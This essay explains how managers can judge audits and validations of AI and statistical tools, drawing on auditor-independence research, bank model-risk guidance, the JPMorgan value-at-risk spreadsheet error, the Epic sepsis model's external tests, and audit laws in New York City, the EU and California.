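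The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. If they are too obvious, such as a forecast of 8,000 pallets instead of 80, managers will catch them and the company will learn nothing about the mistakes that matter. Some should be omissions, such as a forecast that leaves out a promotion, since people find these hardest to notice. The company also needs to count how often managers flag correct outputs, because otherwise a manager who flags everything will get a perfect score.

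Planted errors can also make a good tool look bad. If 2% of its outputs contain serious errors and the company plants errors in another 2%, managers who catch them will see it fail about twice as often as it really does. They may start to reject good advice, so the company should tell them afterwards which errors were planted. But even managers who underestimate the tool's accuracy may not check it properly. The students in the flight experiment thought the aid's directions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%, and they still followed most of the wrong ones.

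The same method can also test the reviewer who re-examines accepted outputs. If somebody plants ten errors in her sample and she finds seven, her estimated detection rate is the 70% used above. Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate, because finding seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

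## What makes an audit worth relying on

A company can plant errors to test its own reviewer, but it can rarely test an outside auditor this way. A manager who hears only that a tool passed has to judge the audit by how it was set up. She needs to know whether the auditor was independent, what he could access, whether he tested the tool for a use like hers, whether the result still holds, and whether she would have heard about a failure.

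Suppose that half of the forecasting tools on sale would be good enough for our purchasing manager, and that a sound audit passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. (These figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the chance that a tool is good from 50% to 82%. The closer the pass rate of bad tools is to that of good ones, the less she learns from a pass, and if the two rates are equal, she learns nothing.

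### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A supplier that wants a certificate usually picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who fails too many tools may lose customers to a more lenient one. If half of all auditors gave in to this pressure and passed every tool, 95% of good tools and 60% of bad ones would pass. A pass would then raise the manager's confidence only to 61%.

There is good evidence from pollution control that an audit's accuracy depends on how the auditor is chosen, paid and checked. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own environmental auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat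 some of their measurements. Auditors working in the usual way often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change had the largest effect. Also, a second measurement at a chimney shows fairly clearly whether the first was reported honestly, whereas two honest auditors could disagree about a forecasting tool. A manager could still usefully ask who chose the auditor and whether anyone repeats the tests.

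### What the auditor can see

An honest auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the supplier controls the evidence. Suppose the supplier tries its tool on five sets of past sales and shows the auditor only the best result. A bad tool has a 20% chance of passing on any one set, but a 67% chance of passing on at least one of the five (1 − 0.8⁵) if the results are independent. Nearly every good tool would pass too, so a pass would raise the manager's confidence that the tool is good only to 60%. The auditor could prevent this, without seeing any code, by choosing the sales data and running the tool himself.

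He would need more access to find out why a tool fails. For example, he would have to see the training data to discover that a supplier trained its model on weeks when the shelves were empty. Suppliers often keep such information secret. The Federal Reserve considers it sound practice for a bank to learn about the design, development data and performance of any model it buys from a vendor, and to keep comparing the model's outputs with what later happens. Our wholesaler could make that comparison without the supplier's help, as long as somebody saves the forecasts.

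Some researchers hope to get round the secrecy with cryptography, which could let a supplier prove that a particular model scored 90% on a particular set of data without revealing the model. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that making AI verifiable in this way can undermine accountability. Researchers have to simplify messy questions of governance to make them verifiable by computer, and Paris and colleagues argue that they commit systematic fallacies when they do. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and people end up trusting the process when they shouldn't. For instance, a supplier of forecasting tools could give a valid proof of its score on a year without any promotions, but that score wouldn't show how well the tool forecasts during promotions.

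The critique applies to technical verification under limited access, not to audits in general. There is also a decent case for a narrow proof, because it lets our manager know that the supplier neither made up the 90% nor ran the test on a different model. Without it, she has only the supplier's word. The proof leaves her worse off only if she thinks it covers more than it does, and we can't learn from a conceptual argument how often people make that mistake. Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits that examine the developer's whole organisation. These would close some of the loopholes, but they require the kind of access that cryptographic methods are meant to avoid.

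### Whether the test resembles the manager's decision

An auditor who is independent and sees everything may still test the wrong thing. Suppose he requires an average error below 10% across the wholesaler's 100 products. The tool's forecasts miss by an average of 5% for the 90 products that sell steadily and 50% for the ten on promotion. The overall average is 9.5%, so the tool passes. But the manager bought the tool for the promotions, and she could order the steady products almost as well from memory.

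The criteria also have to weight errors the way she would. An average error gives the same weight to ten pallets too many as to ten too few. If an unsold pallet of water can wait a week in the warehouse but an empty shelf sends customers to a competitor, a tool that regularly forecasts too little could pass the audit and still cost her money every week.

In the worst case, the test is unrelated to how she uses the tool. Good and bad tools then pass equally often, so her confidence should stay at 50%, however careful the auditor was. She could spot this by reading the audit's scope, although the experiments on corporate reports suggest that many readers misjudge what an auditor covered.

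### When a pass expires

Suppliers update their tools, sometimes without telling anyone. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance of a change so large that the audit result no longer applies and the tool is again as likely to be bad as good. After a year, the chance that a tool that passed is good would fall from 82% to about 67%.

Bank regulators have started to worry that validating a generative AI system once may not be enough. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' AI. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the OCC recognises that this problem may arise if a system's answers vary from one run to the next or if its behaviour changes with a new model, a new prompt or a vendor's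 modification. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that vendors may replace the underlying model, or add AI to a product the bank already uses, without any change to the contract.

An audit result can also become outdated when the tool hasn't changed, as when a recession makes a credit model's recommendations worse. So it would help if every audit report listed the version tested, the period the data came from, and the changes that would void the result. Rechecking on a fixed schedule is simpler, but it wastes effort on a stable model and is too slow for one that changes every month. The OCC has told community banks that they needn't validate their models every year if a different schedule suits their risks, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

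### Failures that nobody hears about

If auditors keep failures confidential, a supplier that fails can try another auditor. Again assuming independent results, a bad tool has a 59% chance of passing at least one of four audits, and a good tool is almost certain to pass at least one. A manager who sees only the pass should be about 63% confident that the tool is good.

Now suppose the failures are published, and she can see that the tool failed three audits before passing the fourth. A good tool would produce this record about once in 1,100 tries and a bad one about once in ten, so the chance that this tool is good is below 1%, even though its certificate is the same as before.

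If customers who find serious errors after an audit report them only to the supplier, the auditor has no reason to reopen the case, and other buyers keep relying on the pass. A buyer can ask for a contract clause requiring the supplier to tell its customers about such errors, but this may be hard to enforce because the supplier learns of most of them first.

### How managers judge an auditor's competence

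Managers can't easily see whether these conditions hold, so they may judge an audit by how the auditors seem to work. Betti, DeSimone and colleagues tested this in *The impacts of the use of data analytics* with 120 middle and upper managers in the US, recruited online in 2020. The managers played the chief executive of a fictional online retailer and read about its internal audit department. In some versions, the auditors checked samples by hand, while in others they used software to check the full data and predict trends. The researchers also varied whether the auditors spent all their time on audits or half of it advising management.

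| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Without | With | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, without and with data analytics | 8.23 | 8.76 | .051 |
| Relevance of recommendations, without and with advisory work | 7.88 | 8.63 | .021 |
| Working relationship with management, without and with advisory work | 6.70 | 7.57 | .062 |
| Objectivity, without and with advisory work | 7.32 | 7.20 | .765 |

Managers rated auditors who used software to check every transaction as slightly more competent. This is reasonable, since a full check can find errors that a sample would miss. But the evidence for this effect is weak, because competence was the only one of seven ratings on which data analytics made a clear overall difference. If data analytics had no effect on any of the ratings, there would still be up to a 31% chance of at least one p-value this low among the seven.

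Auditors who spend half their time advising management may later have to audit systems they helped to design. Yet the managers rated these auditors as no less objective and preferred their recommendations. One experiment of this size can't rule out a small effect, and the managers may have been right that good auditors can do both jobs. Still, the result suggests that managers won't reliably notice a threat to independence even when the description they read contains one.

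None of the managers had evidence about how many errors the auditors caught, and the case concerned ordinary internal auditors, not people who validate AI. Consumers seem to consider the type of institution. *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, by Blösser and Weihrauch, found that they approved most of governments as certifiers of AI, followed by non-profit bodies and then for-profit firms. A government agency has less reason to please a supplier, but it may still be poor at testing forecasts.

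### Independent validation in banks

Banks have spent longer than most companies trying to make internal checks trustworthy. SR 11-7, the US guidance that shaped this work, came out in April 2011. Under it, a model's validators generally weren't supposed to have built the model, use it, or have a stake in whether it passed. Its central idea was effective challenge, which depended on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator whose bonus depends on the trading desk's profits lacks the right incentive.

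In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. The new version keeps effective challenge but loosens much of the rest. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists a narrower definition of "model" among the main changes. SR 11-7 asked banks to review each model at least once a year, whereas the timing now depends on the model and how the bank uses it. The regulators expect the new version to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act if poor management of models makes a bank unsafe.

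The new guidance also says that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk department. That is true, since an independent unit can do sloppy work. But a manager outside the unit can check on an organisation chart whom the validators report to, and has no comparable way to check the rigour of their review.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. The guidance allows exceptions, for example when the business urgently needs the model. In those cases it suggests telling people about the model's limitations and perhaps restricting its use. A manager in a bank therefore shouldn't assume that a model has passed validation just because her colleagues are using it.

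The guidance does not cover generative AI or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). The OCC said at the time that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use them. By October, regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times and based on unnamed sources.

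The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes its four illustrative levels of risk, which depend on what could go wrong and how much the AI does by itself. A simple agent that can send customers' money may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. Steptoe notes that the OCC also wants its examiners to consider whether the people overseeing an AI have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank manager who uses a generative tool therefore can't rely on the framework alone and still has to find out what her own bank tested.

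### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

The best-known failure of model approval in banking involved an ordinary statistical model. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives that its Chief Investment Office had traded. The bank limited the traders' risk partly by using value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period. For example, a portfolio with a one-day value at risk of $100 million at 95% confidence should lose more than that on only about one day in 20.

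In January 2012, the office was over its own limit and had helped push the whole bank over its limit too. According to the Senate investigation quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated the risk, and the office hurriedly switched to a new one. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, another summary of the investigation, reports that the new model halved the calculated risk overnight.

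The magazine CFO, summarising the bank's own inquiry, reported that a risk committee had approved the model. An internal group had reviewed it and found that staff did the calculations on spreadsheets, which the group considered "error prone". The model went into use despite this finding, and the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations.

*Spreadsheet Snags* (Treasury & Risk, 2013) reports that one of the spreadsheets contained a formula error that lowered the value at risk. According to the bank's inquiry, the formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the change is 1 point and the average is 2.5, so the correct answer is 40%. Dividing by the sum, 5, gives 20%. Because the sum is always twice the average, the error halved every result and made the market look half as volatile as it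 was. The error may not explain the whole fall in the calculated risk, because the analysts had already wanted a less conservative model.

A validator could have approved the theory behind the model without noticing this error. Under the 2026 guidance, simple spreadsheet arithmetic doesn't count as a model, but a value-at-risk model does because it rests on statistical theory. The guidance asks validators to check a model's construction as well as its design, and in this case a few sums by hand would have been enough to find the error.

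The risk managers who should have challenged the traders were in a weak position to do so. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the senior risk officer in the bank's Chief Investment Office first reported to Ina Drew, who ran the office and supervised its top traders. After regulators raised concerns, the bank changed his reporting line in 2009. Asked whether this had made a difference in practice, he answered, "Not really." The post of chief risk officer for the office was vacant throughout 2011. The bank's inquiry found that some risk managers felt accountable mainly to the office they were supposed to monitor.

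An accurate model might not have prevented the loss. The portfolio breached every risk limit the subcommittee examined, and none of the breaches led to an analysis of whether the trading was too risky. The bank treated its limits as prompts for discussion, and the traders' manager used those discussions to attack the measurements. Another model indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, and a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to Insider Monkey. The subcommittee concluded that the existing measures could have limited the loss if people had heeded them.

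The approval mattered because it gave the traders a lower number that looked official. A manager who saw the halved figure in February could not tell that the portfolio was as dangerous as before, or that the model's reviewers had doubts about the spreadsheets. The bank had failed to put into practice SR 11-7's guidance on effective challenge, which was already ten months old. If the reviewers' doubts had appeared next to the figure, readers would at least have had a reason to ask for the old calculation as well.

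### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals offer a clearer comparison between a developer's claims and an outside test. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, sold a model to predict it from a patient's records. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any large independent test appeared.

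Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a value of 0.63. With the alarm set at a score within the range that Epic recommended, the stays divided as follows:

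| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught a third of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who developed sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one. Patients had a 6.6% chance of sepsis overall and a 5.4% chance when there was no alert, so the absence of an alert gave staff very little reason to relax.

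Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but not the area under the curve, which measures how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently, which probably accounts for some of the gap. A hospital manager who read Epic's figure would have needed to know which definition of sepsis it used.

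In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. Epic had adopted a definition of sepsis onset that doctors more commonly accept, made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't measure the current version's performance.

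A model that gives a high score after a doctor has ordered treatment for sepsis will look accurate but give the doctor no new information. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues retested Epic's earlier model at Michigan and varied which predictions they counted. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An auditor could truthfully report the first figure, but a hospital that wants an early warning needs one of the other two.

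Many hospitals still don't test models on their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their health records system. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models and those with healthier finances were more likely to test. The figures are three years old and may well have risen. The hospitals also reported the figures themselves, and a hospital that had tested one model out of ten could have answered yes.

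A basic local test isn't very demanding. With 200 cases of sepsis, a hospital could estimate the share that a model catches to within about 7 percentage points, which is easily enough to tell a third from two thirds. At Michigan's rate, 200 cases would take about 3,000 hospital stays. A large hospital could collect these in a month or two by running the model in the background before anyone acted on its alerts. A small rural hospital might need a year or more, and it would be better off pooling its data with similar hospitals than relying on a test from a university clinic.

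### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the law guarantees some of these conditions for only a few business uses of AI. Even for those uses, the required check may have little to do with whether an output is right.

| | What it covers | Who does the checking | What a manager still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A hiring tool and an employer's use of it | An independent auditor, yearly | Whether the tool picks good candidates |
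| EU AI Act | A high-risk system, before it goes on sale | Usually the supplier | Whether an outsider would agree |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | The auditors themselves | The state keeps a register | Whether a particular audit was any good |

New York City has required audits of hiring tools since July 2023. An employer using software that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote must have had it audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the supplier. As written, these requirements are stricter than those behind most certificates a manager will come across.

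The audit covers only bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The city sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would get a ratio close to 1 for every group, so a high ratio doesn't show that a tool judges candidates well. An employer that hasn't used the tool before may also rely on an audit that used other employers' data, so the applicants in the audit may be very different from its own.

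Few employers seem to have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because an employer that decides its software doesn't substantially affect hiring has no duty to publish anything. Outsiders can't check that decision. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. A job applicant or manager who finds no audit report therefore can't tell whether the tool is exempt, unaudited or audited with unfavorable results.

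The EU AI Act is broader. It requires a conformity assessment before a supplier puts a high-risk system on the market, and high-risk uses include hiring and assessing creditworthiness. For most of these uses, the supplier carries out the assessment itself. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval, such as certain medical devices. A conformity mark on a hiring tool therefore usually means that the supplier has checked its own work, which isn't an external check in the sense used here. The Act does address expiry, because the supplier must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but the supplier also first decides whether a change is substantial.

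The Act also mentions automation bias by name. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, and companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. Few other legal provisions anywhere address the manager's side of the problem. These requirements may not achieve much by themselves, because general warnings to be sceptical have worked poorly in experiments. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems didn't yet apply in late 2026, so there is no evidence either way.

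California's AB 1405 would instead regulate the auditors. As introduced, the bill would require them to enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law requires, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Collecting complaints in one place could make it harder for a lenient auditor to stay in business. But enrolment wouldn't test competence, so a manager couldn't assume that an enrolled auditor is competent.

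None of this would help either of the managers in our examples. Ordering bottled water isn't a high-risk use under the EU Act, and neither is lending to restaurant chains, because the Act covers the creditworthiness of people, not companies. A law requiring audits of AI developers wouldn't help them either. An auditor could confirm that a developer has sound security and tests its models for dangerous abilities, but that wouldn't help the purchasing manager decide whether to order 80 pallets.

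She can get more from the contract with her supplier. National Law Review suggests that banks ask their AI vendors for audit rights, notice of material changes, prompt reports of incidents, and clear terms on who pays for errors. A wholesaler could ask for the same things, plus permission to test the tool on its own past sales before it signs. A small customer may not get all of them. The test is the one to insist on, because it requires little from the supplier and a refusal would give her reason to doubt the tool.
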